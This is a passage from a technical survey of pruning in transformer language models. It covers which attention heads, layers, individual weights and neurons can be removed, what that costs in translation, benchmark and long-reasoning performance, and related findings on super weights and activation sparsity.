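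Voita and colleagues applied the gates to a fully trained model and kept training the encoder's weights along with them. They froze the decoder so that it couldn't take over the work of the removed heads. On news text, removing 38 of the 48 encoder heads lowered the BLEU score by 0.15. On film and television subtitles, which have much shorter sentences, four heads were enough to stay within 0.25 BLEU of the full model. Heads with positional or syntactic functions were the last to be removed. When 17 heads were left, at least one still performed each function they had identified.

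With about a fifth of their encoder heads left, Michel and colleagues' model, which was not retrained, lost roughly six BLEU points, while Voita and colleagues' model, which continued training as heads were removed, lost 0.15. The models differ in size and target language, and the gates have the advantage of selecting heads jointly, whereas the gradient score rates them one by one. But the continued training probably accounts for much of the gap, because it allows the surviving heads to take over work from the ones being removed. Voita and colleagues saw this in their most heavily pruned models, where positional heads began to track grammatical relations as well.

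The two experiments therefore answer different questions. Pruning without retraining tests whether the existing weights can do the job with fewer heads. Pruning with retraining tests whether there is some other setting of the weights, within reach of the current one, that can do it. A positive answer to the latter question supports the first premise in the form that matters to engineers, but it says little about how much the deleted heads were contributing. (A later section discusses whether the same heads survive if one repeats the procedure.)

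In another set of runs, Voita and colleagues put gates on all three kinds of attention. They also trained new models from scratch with exactly the heads that had survived. These are the results for news text:

| Heads left | Encoder / decoder / decoder-to-encoder | BLEU after pruning | BLEU when trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 144 (all) | 48 / 48 / 48 | 29.6 | – |
| 75 | 14 / 31 / 30 | 29.62 | 29.47 |
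| 58 | 12 / 21 / 25 | 29.36 | 28.95 |
| 36 | 8 / 13 / 15 | 29.06 | 28.56 |
| 26 | 5 / 9 / 12 | 28.90 | 28.41 |

Almost half of all heads could be removed without any loss of quality, compared with a fifth in Michel and colleagues' model. The last column shows that a model pruned to a small size does better than one trained at that size, by about half a BLEU point in the sparsest cases. Voita and colleagues suggest that heads are less likely to learn important roles when there are few of them from the start. If so, some heads that are unnecessary in the finished model were useful during training.

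### Heads and feedforward layers in OPT-66B

Both studies used small models trained for one task. Bansal and colleagues ran the experiment on OPT-66B, which was trained on general text and had to do 14 tasks from a prompt alone. Most tasks require choosing among given answers, for example about everyday physics or what a pronoun refers to. For each task, the researchers ranked the model's 4,608 heads by gradient score and removed them ten percent at a time without retraining. Average accuracy hardly changed until about 70 percent of the heads were gone.

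Accuracy was more sensitive to the removal of feedforward layers. On average, it held up only until Bansal and colleagues had removed about 20 percent of them, or about 10 percent when the prompt included worked examples. But when the prompt contained no examples or only one, removing any single feedforward layer from the first thirty layers left accuracy the same or better on the vast majority of tasks. Removing just one of certain later feedforward layers could raise or lower accuracy on particular tasks by as much as 20 points.

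The two percentages don't directly compare attention with feedforward computation, because a feedforward layer is a much larger unit than a head. In OPT-66B, it has as many parameters as 144 heads, twice the number in a layer. Removing a feedforward layer also deletes all of its neurons, including any that matter, whereas someone removing heads can choose the least useful ones from each layer. A fair comparison would delete neurons one at a time, or else all 72 heads of a layer together. The result does show that the feedforward layers, which hold most of the model's parameters, can't easily be divided into dispensable blocks.

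Removing both kinds of component at once cost more than removing either alone.

| Worked examples in the prompt | Heads removed | Feedforward layers removed | Drop in average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 20% | 5 points |
| One | 70% | 10% | 6 points |
| Five | 60% | 20% | 4 points |

In the first row, the deleted parts hold about 24 billion parameters, more than a third of the model. Losing only five points is impressive, but accuracy is a coarse measure on such tasks, since a model can lose much of its confidence in the right answer and still rank it above the alternatives. On two of the tasks, accuracy without examples rose after 70 percent of the heads were removed, which casts doubt on whether those scores measured much of what the heads do.

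Bansal and colleagues also looked for what the important heads have in common. Using repeated sequences of random tokens, they tested every head for matching, which is finding an earlier occurrence of the current token, and for copying the token that followed it. A head that does both is an induction head. Given "dogs bark, lions roar, dogs", it would attend to "bark" and raise that word's score as the next token. Only a small set of heads in OPT-66B matched well, nearly all in the upper half of the model, and these overlapped with the heads that mattered for the 14 tasks. Removing the least important 20 percent of heads preserved most of the model's total matching ability, which declined sharply only after 40 percent. Copying ability, however, fell steadily from the start, because even unimportant heads have some of it. The overlap is partial, so doing well on an induction test is neither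 necessary nor sufficient for a head to be important.

The heads that could be removed with little effect were also largely the same from task to task. On three tasks that Bansal and colleagues examined closely, removing half the heads barely changed accuracy, even when they chose the heads using another task's ranking. The top 30 percent of heads for a reading-comprehension task and the top 30 percent for a task about causes and effects overlapped by 71 percent, compared with the 30 percent expected by chance. This overlap supports the first premise, because one reduced model can serve several tasks, but it is harder to reconcile with the third, which requires different behaviours to depend on different parts.

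Bansal and colleagues took their findings as a sign that large models of the time may have been undertrained. If so, later models, which were trained on far more text relative to their size, might have fewer attention heads and feedforward layers that can be removed with little loss in performance.

### Deleting whole layers

The coarsest form of removal is to delete a whole layer, including its attention heads and its feedforward layer. The residual stream makes this possible. A layer takes the stream x and passes on x + f(x), so deleting the layer means passing on x. The next layer still receives a vector of the right dimension, and if f(x) was small, that vector is close to the one it would have received without the deletion.

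Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2025), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, a study first posted in 2024, turned this into a procedure. To remove n layers, they looked for the block of n successive layers that changes the stream's direction least. They measured the change at the last token of each text by the angular distance between the vector x that enters the block and the vector y that leaves it:

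d(x, y) = (1/π) · arccos( x·y / (‖x‖ ‖y‖) )

The distance d between the residual stream vectors before and after a block is 0 if they point the same way and ½ if they are at right angles. If a block added a vector at right angles to the stream and a tenth as long, d would be about 0.03. The researchers deleted the block with the smallest average distance, then "healed" the model with a small amount of further training on ordinary web text.

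On MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, accuracy stayed almost flat as more layers were removed, then dropped abruptly to the level of guessing. The drop came when 45 to 55 percent of the layers were removed from the Llama-2 models, 35 percent from Mistral-7B, 25 percent from Phi-2 and 20 percent from the Qwen models. Layers in the second half of a model were usually the easiest to remove. The simpler method of deleting layers backwards from the second-to-last one worked almost as well after healing.

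Other measurements from the same study show that Llama-2 does use the removed layers. The loss on ordinary text increased smoothly with every layer removed, even while the MMLU score stayed flat. Removing any number of layers also lowered scores on two other benchmarks, including GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. Gromov and colleagues suggest that the early layers may hold most of the stored knowledge and the deeper ones may do higher-level computation such as mathematical reasoning.

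Other work explains why the deeper layers are so easy to remove. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) describes experiments that skip one layer and measure how much this changes the computations in all the later ones. Layers in the second half of the model depended very little on each other. Removing one therefore leaves the next layer's input almost unchanged, which is the condition Gromov and colleagues' procedure relies on. But nearly all the layers still affected the prediction of the current token. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) confirms this underuse of depth in Qwen2.5 models of several sizes, with different training methods and tasks of different difficulty. A deep layer in these models seems to refine the prediction directly rather than prepare input for the next layer, so removing it barely disrupts the other layers but still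 loses that refinement.

A small change in direction can also have a large effect. When two answers have nearly equal logits, a short vector pointing from one towards the other is enough to determine which one ranks higher.

### Tasks that need long reasoning

Most of the early results come from tests in which a model picks an answer or translates a sentence. Removing attention heads or feedforward layers does far more damage when a model writes out thousands of tokens of reasoning before it answers, as current models often do.

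Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains*, deleted layers from two open models that reason at length, Qwen3-8B and s1.1-7B. As they removed more layers from Qwen3-8B, its MMLU score declined slowly, but its score on AIME24, a set of thirty competition maths problems, was close to zero once ten percent of the layers (about four of 36) were gone. According to the paper's overview, the AIME24 score collapses after the removal of a single layer. In the detailed experiments, however, Qwen3-8B with one layer missing still did better the longer it was allowed to reason, and the collapse came at two or three. s1.1-7B was more fragile, and its performance fell badly after it lost one layer.

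The generated text often showed what went wrong. The intact Qwen3-8B got stuck repeating a passage on 10 percent of problems. With one layer removed, it did so on 40 percent, and with two removed, on all of them. In other cases, the model reached a promising intermediate result and then kept rechecking the same dead ends.

Long answers should be more sensitive because they give the model more chances to make a mistake. Suppose that removing a layer makes the model choose a wrong token once in a thousand times. This would barely change its score on a test that requires one token. But if any such mistake ruins a 3,000-token solution, the chance of completing one without a mistake is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. On this view, the deleted layer contributes the same modest amount to every task, and its removal does more damage in long reasoning only because the errors accumulate.

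But compounding errors can't be the full explanation. Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, gave models 200 small sums such as (7 + 5) − 6 and looked only at the first token of the answer, so errors could not accumulate. Deleting a single layer near the middle of Llama-3.1-8B still substantially reduced accuracy. Removing certain layers from other models made them fail to balance brackets when writing code. Summaries of news articles, which are also many tokens long, stayed largely stable. So some layers contribute much more to arithmetic or syntax than to other things, and they will look superfluous on benchmarks that use neither.

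Which layers can be removed with little effect depends on the model. Shrestha and colleagues could remove some early layers from Qwen2.5-7B, and some deep ones from Llama-3.1-8B, with minimal effect. Wang and colleagues deleted each layer of s1.1-7B in turn, and almost every deletion lowered its score on AIME24. They conclude that this kind of reasoning relies on contributions spread widely across the layers. AIME24 has only thirty problems, so the scores are noisy, but the pattern is the reverse of what Michel and colleagues saw with encoder heads, most of which could be removed individually without a noticeable loss.

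Attention heads in current models can matter a great deal too. In many of these models, groups of heads share key and value matrices, so the natural unit to delete is a group. The method in *Prune, Update and Trim* (2026) removes a set of key and value matrices together with all the heads that use it. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) reports the effect of removing heads one at a time from the last layer of Qwen3-8B. Most removals lowered GSM8K accuracy little or not at all, but a few lowered it by about 60 percentage points, and heads in the same group tended to have similar effects. No single encoder head in the 2019 translation model had an effect close to that size. Part of such a drop may come from the removal method rather than from lost information, but a pruner would have to keep the head either way.

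These differences between heads are large enough to be useful for pruning. In *Pruning via Causal Attribution Preserves Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models*, Sheth, Lin and colleagues (2026) masked each head in turn on a small set of reasoning problems and used the resulting damage to decide where to delete individual weights. With 10 to 20 percent of the weights removed, their models usually outperformed those pruned with Wanda, a standard method that doesn't measure the effect of removal. The largest relative gain was 61 percent, on a set of hard science questions. The method performed poorly at 50 percent sparsity, which Sheth and colleagues attributed to their coarse estimates for the feedforward layers.

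### How much retraining can repair

Retraining only partly restores reasoning, although it helped Voita and colleagues' translation model a great deal.

Shrestha and colleagues removed a quarter of the layers from several models, then trained what was left of each on answers the intact model had written. This worked much better than training on answers from a standard dataset. A pruned Llama-3.1-8B recovered about 90 percent of its original performance on multiple-choice tests, but only 63.4 percent on tasks where it had to write a solution or a summary.

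Shrestha and colleagues then gave the pruned models the best chance of recovery they could, by training all the weights on GSM8K's own practice problems. Llama-3.1-8B rose from 0.9 percent to 51.5, against 79.3 for the intact model. Qwen2.5-7B rose from 2.1 percent to 65.2, against 89.4. Mistral-7B reached only 11.3, against 46.1. They also examined a released model that had lost half its layers and then been trained on about 94 billion more tokens. It kept roughly half of its reference score on GSM8K. Its makers had used a different procedure, so Shrestha and colleagues treat this result as only suggestive, and they don't claim that full recovery is impossible.

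Wang and colleagues found something similar in competition maths. Training the pruned Qwen3-8B on 10,000 worked solutions almost eliminated the repeated passages, but accuracy improved little and stayed well below that of the original model. The gap widened as they allowed both models more tokens for reasoning.

A pruned model may do well after training on GSM8K problems even if the deleted layers were essential to the original model, because it may have relearned the skill elsewhere. If it still fails after that training, this is better evidence that the deleted layers held something the rest of the model couldn't easily replace.

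The first premise still holds, but it needs to name the task and the type of component. Many heads are dispensable for translation and multiple-choice questions, but fewer feedforward layers are. Many whole layers can be removed if the test is MMLU, but very few, if any, when the model has to reason at length. The experiments on long reasoning cover only models of up to about eight billion parameters, so they don't show how much of this ability a much larger model would lose.

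### Why surplus heads appear

Michel and colleagues repeated their pruning experiment at different stages of training on a smaller German-to-English model, and found that the surplus of heads emerged during training as some heads became more important than others. After the first and second passes through the data, performance fell in proportion to the number of heads removed, whatever their importance scores, as if all the heads mattered about equally. From the tenth pass on, the researchers could remove up to 40 percent of the heads and keep 85 to 90 percent of the score.

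Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026), in *Specialization of softmax attention heads*, reproduce this pattern in a model simple enough to solve mathematically. The input is a sequence of tokens x₁, x₂ and so on, all random noise except one, which also carries a signal. The signal is a combination of F fixed directions, in proportions that vary from one sequence to the next. The model has to pick out the token that carries it. It has H heads, and each head h has a single trainable vector k_h. The head computes k_h·xⱼ for every token, converts these scores into weights a_hj with a softmax, and takes the weighted average of the tokens. The output is the mean over all heads:

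ŷ = (1/H) Σ_h Σⱼ a_hj xⱼ

Training then goes through two phases. In the first, the heads are nearly interchangeable, so they receive nearly the same gradient and all turn towards the average signal. In the second, the tiny random differences between the heads grow until they separate, and they learn the remaining directions one after another, from strongest to weakest. The second phase needs more data than the first, by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the length of the token vectors.

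The data determines the number of directions F, and the model's designer chooses the number of heads H. If H is larger than F, the extra heads end up duplicating what others do. When Sagitova and colleagues pruned their trained models, they could remove close to H − F heads without a significant loss, or about four when there were eight heads and four directions. Even in this tiny model, the remaining heads don't each correspond to one direction, because heads with an ordinary softmax tend to learn mixtures, such as the sum or difference of two directions.

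Surplus heads can't turn off under an ordinary softmax. The weights always add up to one, so a head whose vector matches no token still outputs an average, which is noise. Sagitova and colleagues compared this with two modified versions in which a head's weights can add up to less than one. Heads in those versions specialized more clearly, but once the surplus heads were gone, removing another did more damage than it did with the ordinary softmax.

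The model has one layer, no feedforward part and no matrices to transform what a head copies. Its F is also known, whereas nobody knows how many patterns are worth attending to in real text. The theory can therefore explain how a surplus of heads might arise, but it can't predict that 70 percent of OPT-66B's heads would be surplus.

Adler (2025), in *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention*, offers a different reason for having many heads. Suppose an attention layer has to store many relations like "this token should attend to that one", and the token vectors are too short to keep them all apart. Relations stored in the same head then interfere with each other, and the interference grows with their number. For a fixed total size of the query and key matrices, many small heads can therefore store more relations than a few large ones, even if every token needs to attend to only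 one other. Adler proved this for an idealized layer and saw the same advantage in a full one-layer transformer. On this account, a model with many prunable heads would have more capacity than it needs for the relations it relies on heavily. Adler notes that this fits the head-removal studies but doesn't test it on a trained language model.

The theories differ on what surplus heads do before they are removed. In Sagitova and colleagues' theory, they add noise, at least with the ordinary softmax, so removing them could improve a model. In Adler's, several heads that store the same relation can help to cancel noise, so removing one should do slight harm. Michel and colleagues' experiment with removing single heads doesn't favour either theory, because of the eight removals that made a significant difference, four raised the translation score and four lowered it.

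## Removing single weights, and neurons that stay silent

A model might need an attention head but not most of the weights in it. Engineers have therefore also pruned individual weights. Researchers have also counted how many neurons stay silent while a model runs.

### Magnitude pruning and lottery tickets

The simplest way to choose which weights to remove is magnitude pruning, which deletes the ones closest to zero. To reach 50 percent sparsity, one sorts the weights by absolute value, either within each layer or across the whole network, and sets the lower half to zero. The reasoning is that a small weight multiplied by an ordinary input changes the output very little.

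In 2019, Frankle and Carbin combined magnitude pruning with retraining and proposed the lottery ticket hypothesis. It holds that a large network contains, before training, a much smaller subnetwork that could reach the same accuracy if someone trained it alone. To find such a "winning ticket", one follows four steps:

1. Train the whole network on a task.
2. Prune the smallest of the trained weights.
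3. Reset the remaining weights to the values they had before training.
4. Train the smaller network, and repeat from step 2 until it is sparse enough.

Chen, Frankle and colleagues (2020), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Pre-trained BERT Networks*, applied this to a 110-million-parameter version of BERT. They reset the weights to their pre-trained values rather than random ones. Each round removed a tenth of the remaining weights, so it took 12 rounds to reach 70 percent sparsity and 22 to reach 90 percent. A subnetwork counted as a winning ticket if its score after training was within one standard deviation of the full model's. The table gives the highest sparsity at which they found a winning ticket for six of their eleven tasks (the scores are on different scales).

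| Task | Sparsity | Full BERT | Winning ticket | Random choice of weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding an answer in a passage (SQuAD) | 40% | 88.1 | 87.7 | 31.8 |
| Judging whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA) | 50% | 54.5 | 53.8 | 9.6 |
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI) | 70% | 82.4 | 82.6 | 67.5 |
| Predicting hidden words (BERT's pre-training task) | 70% | 63.5 | 63.2 | 32.3 |
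| Recognizing duplicate questions (QQP) | 90% | 90.2 | 90.0 | 76.3 |
| Working out what a pronoun refers to (WNLI) | 90% | 54.9 | 54.9 | 53.5 |

The last row is weak evidence, because a random tenth of the weights does almost as well on that task as the full model. On the other tasks, the choice of weights clearly matters. Chen and colleagues saw no relation between a task's sparsity and its other properties, such as the amount of training data. Pruning whole heads and layers of BERT gives different results, which the next section describes.

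They also trained each ticket on the other tasks. The 70 percent ticket from the pre-training task worked for all of them, which shows that one subnetwork can serve many tasks. Most of the other tickets transferred poorly or not at all. This does not establish that different behaviours depend on different parts, because two tickets could share most of their weights and still fail on each other's tasks if each lacks a few weights that the other task needs.

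As with other pruning that involves retraining, a ticket's success also doesn't show that its weights did the work in the full trained model.

### Pruning large models without retraining

Repeated retraining takes far too much compute for models with many billions of parameters, and magnitude pruning alone works badly on them. Frantar and Alistarh (2023) found in *SparseGPT* that magnitude pruning preserved OPT-175B's accuracy only up to 10 percent sparsity, and that accuracy collapsed beyond 30 percent. This is likely because large models have a few activations about a hundred times larger than the rest. A small weight that multiplies one of these can affect the output more than a large weight elsewhere.

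Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, take this into account with a method they call Wanda. It scores the weight from input j to output i as

S_ij = |W_ij| · ‖X_j‖₂

where ‖X_j‖₂ is the square root of the sum of input j's squared values over a sample of text. The sample can be small, and Sun and colleagues used 128 passages from the web. Wanda then deletes the lowest-scoring weights separately for each output.

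Suppose an output has four inputs, and we must remove half of its weights. To keep the arithmetic simple, we use a sample of one token, on which the inputs are 10, 1, 2 and 0.5.

| Input's value | Weight | Wanda score | Kept by magnitude | Kept by Wanda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2 | 2.0 | no | yes |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | yes | no |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.0 | yes | yes |
| 0.5 | −0.4 | 0.2 | no | no |

The intact output is 2.0 + 0.9 + 1.0 − 0.2 = 3.7. Magnitude pruning reduces it to 1.9, while Wanda reduces it only to 3.0, even though Wanda deletes the largest of the four weights.

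SparseGPT, the method of Frantar and Alistarh, also adjusts the weights that remain. It works through the model one matrix at a time, looking for a sparse matrix Ŵ that keeps the error ‖WX − ŴX‖² on the sample small. With H = XXᵀ, which records how the inputs vary together, deleting weight w_m from a row adds an error of

ε_m = w_m² / [H⁻¹]_mm

provided that the other weights in the row change by −(w_m / [H⁻¹]_mm) times column m of H⁻¹. In the example, suppose that the third input is always about twice the second. One could then delete the weight of 0.9, raise the third weight from 0.5 to 0.95, and still get an output of about 3.7. Sun and colleagues show that if one ignores all such correlations between inputs, ε_m becomes the square of the Wanda score.

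They tested both methods at 50 percent sparsity on seven sets of questions, without any retraining. These are the average accuracies:

| Model | Intact | Magnitude | SparseGPT | Wanda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 60.0 | 46.9 | 54.9 | 54.2 |
| LLaMA-65B | 67.0 | 62.7 | 66.3 | 66.7 |
| Llama-2-70B | 67.1 | 60.9 | 67.3 | 67.0 |

Larger models lose less. Frantar and Alistarh saw the same trend in OPT, and could delete 60 percent of the weights of the 175-billion-parameter version, more than 100 billion, with a negligible rise in perplexity. (Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token. A model with a perplexity of 10 is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.)

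This is strong evidence for the first premise, at least for large models and tasks of this kind, but much weaker evidence for the second. In the example, the weight of 0.9 supplied about a quarter of the output, and SparseGPT could delete it only by adjusting another weight to compensate. Wanda doesn't change the remaining weights, so Sun and colleagues conclude that the sparse subnetwork already exists within the original weights. But Wanda removes the same share of weights from every output, so each head and neuron keeps about half of its incoming weights, and the model may still need all of its heads and neurons.

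### Which abilities fail first

As with the removal of layers, these favourable results come mostly from short answers. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *To Reason but Not to Stop*, pruned models that write out long chains of reasoning. They used SparseGPT, with examples of such reasoning as the sample text. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained to reason got these scores:

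| Test | Intact | 50% sparse | 60% sparse |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, two hardest levels | 88.4 | 82.4 | 67.6 |
| AIME 2025 (competition maths) | 54.2 | 35.8 | 26.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 73.2 | 62.4 | 37.6 |

An 8-billion-parameter Llama model did worse, with its average over the three tests dropping from 58.4 to 43.3 and then to 14.7.

Part of the loss came from answers that never ended. At 60 percent sparsity, about 40 percent of the 14-billion-parameter model's unfinished answers on MATH-500 already contained the right result, typically an eighth of the way through. The model then kept checking and repeating itself until it reached the 16,384-token limit. Raising the limit to 65,536 barely changed accuracy on the competition problems. When Nguyen and colleagues fed the pruned models the intact model's reasoning, the pruned models still gave a high probability to stopping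 where the intact model had stopped. This ability weakened only at 70 percent sparsity.

It's less clear how much of the damage from pruning comes from answers that loop instead of ending. Nguyen and colleagues found a direction in the residual stream that distinguishes the two kinds of answer, and steered the model by adding that direction during generation. This raised the 14-billion-parameter model's average score by 3.7 points at 50 percent sparsity and 3.1 at 60 percent, but pruning had lowered it by 11.7 and 27.9 points. A better way of making the model stop might recover more. At 60 percent sparsity, however, training the remaining weights raised its programming score from 37.6 to 51.8, far more than steering did, which suggests that pruning had also removed some of the model's ability.

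Pruned models can also fail to produce short answers unaided. Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Benchmark Illusion*, used Wanda to delete half the weights of Qwen3-8B and asked it factual questions in several languages. Its accuracy fell by 1.1 percentage points in English and by 21.3 in Swahili. Of the Swahili questions that the intact model could answer with or without a list of options, the pruned model could answer 39 percent only with the list.

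In those cases, the right answer had usually dropped a few places in the ranking, with its first token at a median rank of 3.5 out of about 152,000. Asked when the Azores were discovered, the intact model answered "Around 1427" and the pruned one "the 15th century", but the first token of the original answer still ranked third. Across languages, pruning lowered the share of questions that the model's top choice answered correctly from 46.9 to 37.8 percent. The share with at least one correct answer in ten random samples hardly changed, from 57.0 to 56.3 percent. Smaller Qwen models more often also lost the ability to pick the right option.

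It seems likely that pruning adds small errors to many computations at once, and that the answers with the smallest lead are the first to lose the top rank. If the deleted weights had held the Swahili facts, we would expect those answers to drop much further down the ranking.

Mixture-of-experts models lose abilities in a similar order when they use fewer experts per token. *You Only Need 2/3 of the Chosen Experts* (2026) reports that Qwen3-30B-A3B, which normally uses eight, kept 60.4 percent of its score on knowledge questions when it used only two, but 13.5 percent on maths and code. With six experts, however, it lost a slightly larger share of its score on knowledge questions than on maths and code, so the order depends on how many experts are removed.

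### What happens to features inside a pruned model

Test scores are weak evidence of whether the pruned model still represents the same things internally. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, studied this with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that learns to rebuild a residual-stream vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. These directions are usually called features, and some correspond to recognizable concepts.

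Borobia and colleagues trained separate autoencoders on the intact and pruned versions of three models of one to two billion parameters. They counted a feature of the intact model as surviving if it and a feature from the pruned model's autoencoder were each other's closest match, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. At 30 percent sparsity, 79 percent of Gemma 2 2B's features survived pruning with Wanda, and 21 percent survived magnitude pruning. Features that were active on few tokens survived most often. In Gemma 3 1B, after magnitude pruning at 30 percent, 76 percent of the rarest fifth of features survived, but only 15 percent of the most frequent fifth did. They suggest that frequent features rely on weights that many other features share, and so are more likely to lose some of them.

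That explanation is open to doubt because two autoencoders trained on the same model from different random starting values shared fewer than 4 percent of their features, far fewer than the intact and pruned models appeared to share. A pruned model can hardly resemble the original more closely than the original resembles itself across training runs. The comparisons across models used a single reference seed, so the matching dictionaries probably began from the same random values. Rare features get fewer training updates and may have stayed closer to that common starting point. In Gemma 3 1B at 50 percent Wanda sparsity, 65 percent of the rarest features "survived" even though perplexity had risen from 64 to 34,020, a level at which the model was unusable.

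Borobia and colleagues also removed features one at a time from the intact and pruned models. Features that survived pruning affected the output no more than those that didn't, and the two groups' effects differed by at most 1.2 percent. But the procedure replaces the whole residual-stream vector with the autoencoder's imperfect reconstruction, and the resulting error contributes to both groups' measured effects. That error could easily hide a difference between single features, so the experiment doesn't show whether pruning spares the features that matter most.

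### Single weights that ruin a model

Half the weights of a large model may be dispensable, but a few are essential. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) set one of Llama-7B's roughly seven billion weights to zero. The model's average accuracy on seven tests fell from 70.1 to 35.1 percent, and its perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 5.7 to 1,211. Deleting 7,000 other large weights, some of them larger than this one, lowered accuracy by less than a percentage point. Yu and colleagues found one to six such "super weights" in each model they examined.

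Super weights are in the second matrix of a feedforward layer, usually an early one. In Llama-7B, one neuron in such a layer has an unusually large value, and the super weight multiplies it into a huge entry in the residual stream. Later layers carry this entry almost unchanged, and it appears in the same place with the same size whatever the prompt is. Without the super weight, the model gives far too much probability to common words. The intact model completed "Summer is hot. Winter is" with "cold" at 81.4 percent, but after the deletion its top choice was "the", at 9.0 percent.

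In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) confirmed the collapse in five models using Yu and colleagues' coordinates. In OLMo-1B, the same nine weight positions produced the largest spikes on all 1,000 test passages. They also deleted the largest weights in five other models, mostly newer, with no measurable effect. Those models may still have super weights, because Yu and colleagues locate them by spikes in the activations rather than by weight size.

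Super weights show that importance is extremely uneven across weights, which supports part of the localization argument, but they don't show where any one behaviour resides. Suppose someone tries to find where a model stores the fact that Rome is in Italy by deleting weights one by one until the model stops giving the right answer. The super weight would pass this test, but it would also pass for every other fact, and for translation and arithmetic, because removing it breaks everything. Evidence that a part is specific to one behaviour has to include other behaviours that survive the part's removal.

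The huge entry is also nearly constant, so it gives the later layers little information about the prompt. It is an extreme case of a component whose average matters more than its variation. After deleting the weight, Yu and colleagues found that restoring the entry recovered about 42 percent of the lost accuracy. The rest of the damage must come from the weight's effects elsewhere, perhaps on other tokens.

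Super weights are also an inconvenient place to change a model. Subramanian and colleagues trained only the largest weights of OLMo-1B, between 100 and 8,192 of them, on science questions. Accuracy fell from 61 percent to about 25 percent, the level expected from guessing. Training 4,096 randomly chosen weights from the same matrices instead raised accuracy from 61 to 64 percent.

### Neurons that are silent on most tokens

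Activation sparsity is easiest to measure in models whose nonlinear function is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. In *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon*, Li, You and colleagues (2022) trained T5-Base, a Google model with 3,072 neurons in each feedforward layer. Before training, about half the neurons were active on any given token, as expected from random weights. After training, an average of 2.7 percent were active, or about 83 per layer. The share ranged from 1.1 to 12 percent across layers. Wider models had more active neurons, but these made up a smaller share of the total.

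Different neurons were active on different tokens. Li and colleagues recorded activity in the first layer on about 410,000 tokens and found that every neuron was active at least occasionally, but about 93 percent were active less than a tenth of the time.

A small share of active neurons is not evidence that those neurons represent anything, or that each responds to its own kind of input. Li and colleagues tested whether sparsity depends on meaningful data by training image models on pictures with random labels. Fewer than 10 percent of neurons in each layer were active even when all the labels were random. Sparsity also emerged when the images were random noise. They proved that, in a simplified network, the first steps of training push activations down, and they suggest that sparsity comes from the training process itself.

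*Deja Vu* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) skips silent neurons to run models faster. Liu and colleagues first ran each input twice through OPT models of 30 to 175 billion parameters. The first run used the whole model and recorded which heads and neurons had the largest outputs, and the second used only those. The results were nearly the same with up to 80 percent of the heads and 95 percent of the neurons switched off. Liu and colleagues estimate that these hold about 85 percent of the parameters. They then trained small predictors to guess in advance which heads and neurons each input would need, and generated text with OPT-175B more than twice as fast as with a leading alternative.

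They call this contextual sparsity and distinguish it from pruning because different inputs need different heads and neurons. If each token used a random 5 percent of the neurons, 100 tokens would together use more than 99 percent of them (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰). The sets that real tokens use overlap more than random ones, so the total grows more slowly, but an ability that has to work on thousands of different inputs can still depend on most of the model.

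### Dead neurons and neurons that detect words

Some neurons never become active. In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) ran OPT models of up to 66 billion parameters on more than 20 million tokens of varied text, including encyclopedia articles, legal documents and code. In some early layers of the largest model, more than 70 percent of the neurons were "dead", meaning that they stayed at zero throughout, but there were no dead neurons in the second half of the model.

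A dead neuron is the clearest case of a removable part that contributes nothing, though a neuron that looks dead may respond to something too rare to appear in the sample. A neuron that activates on one token in 100 million would probably look dead in this sample, but would activate about ten thousand times in a trillion tokens of training text. Deleting it could make the model worse at handling an unusual language or file format without affecting any ordinary test.

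Many of the active neurons in the early layers had a narrow function. Voita and colleagues called a neuron a token detector if five or fewer tokens accounted for at least 95 percent of its activity and it was active at least 95 percent of the time when those tokens appeared. The tokens were typically variants of one word, such as "school", "School" and "schools". OPT-66B had 5,351 token detectors. Other neurons detected sequences of two or three tokens, and some responded to a token's position regardless of the text. More than 80 percent of the token detectors wrote a vector pointing away from the token they had detected, apparently to clear it from the residual stream and make room for a prediction of the next one.

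These neurons are good evidence that a nameable unit can have a definite function. But the 5,351 neurons are only about 0.2 percent of those in OPT-66B, and recognizing the word "school" is much simpler than the behaviours people want to localize. Voita and colleagues plausibly suggest that such neurons cluster in the early layers because those layers process words and short phrases, which are few enough for some to have their own neurons. Later layers process many more concepts than they have neurons, so the concepts have to share neurons.

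### Silence in current models

OPT and the original T5 are unusual by today's standards because they use ReLU. *Prox* (2026) notes that gated feedforward layers have largely replaced it, and that the most common version, SwiGLU, is in the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Mistral models. Its formula is

FFN(x) = (xW_up ⊙ SiLU(xW_gate)) W_down

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry and SiLU(z) = z/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Like GELU, SiLU turns negative numbers into small values rather than zeros (−1 becomes about −0.27 and −5 about −0.03), and even −0.03 can matter if the other factor is large. Any count of silent or dead neurons in such a model therefore depends on a threshold.

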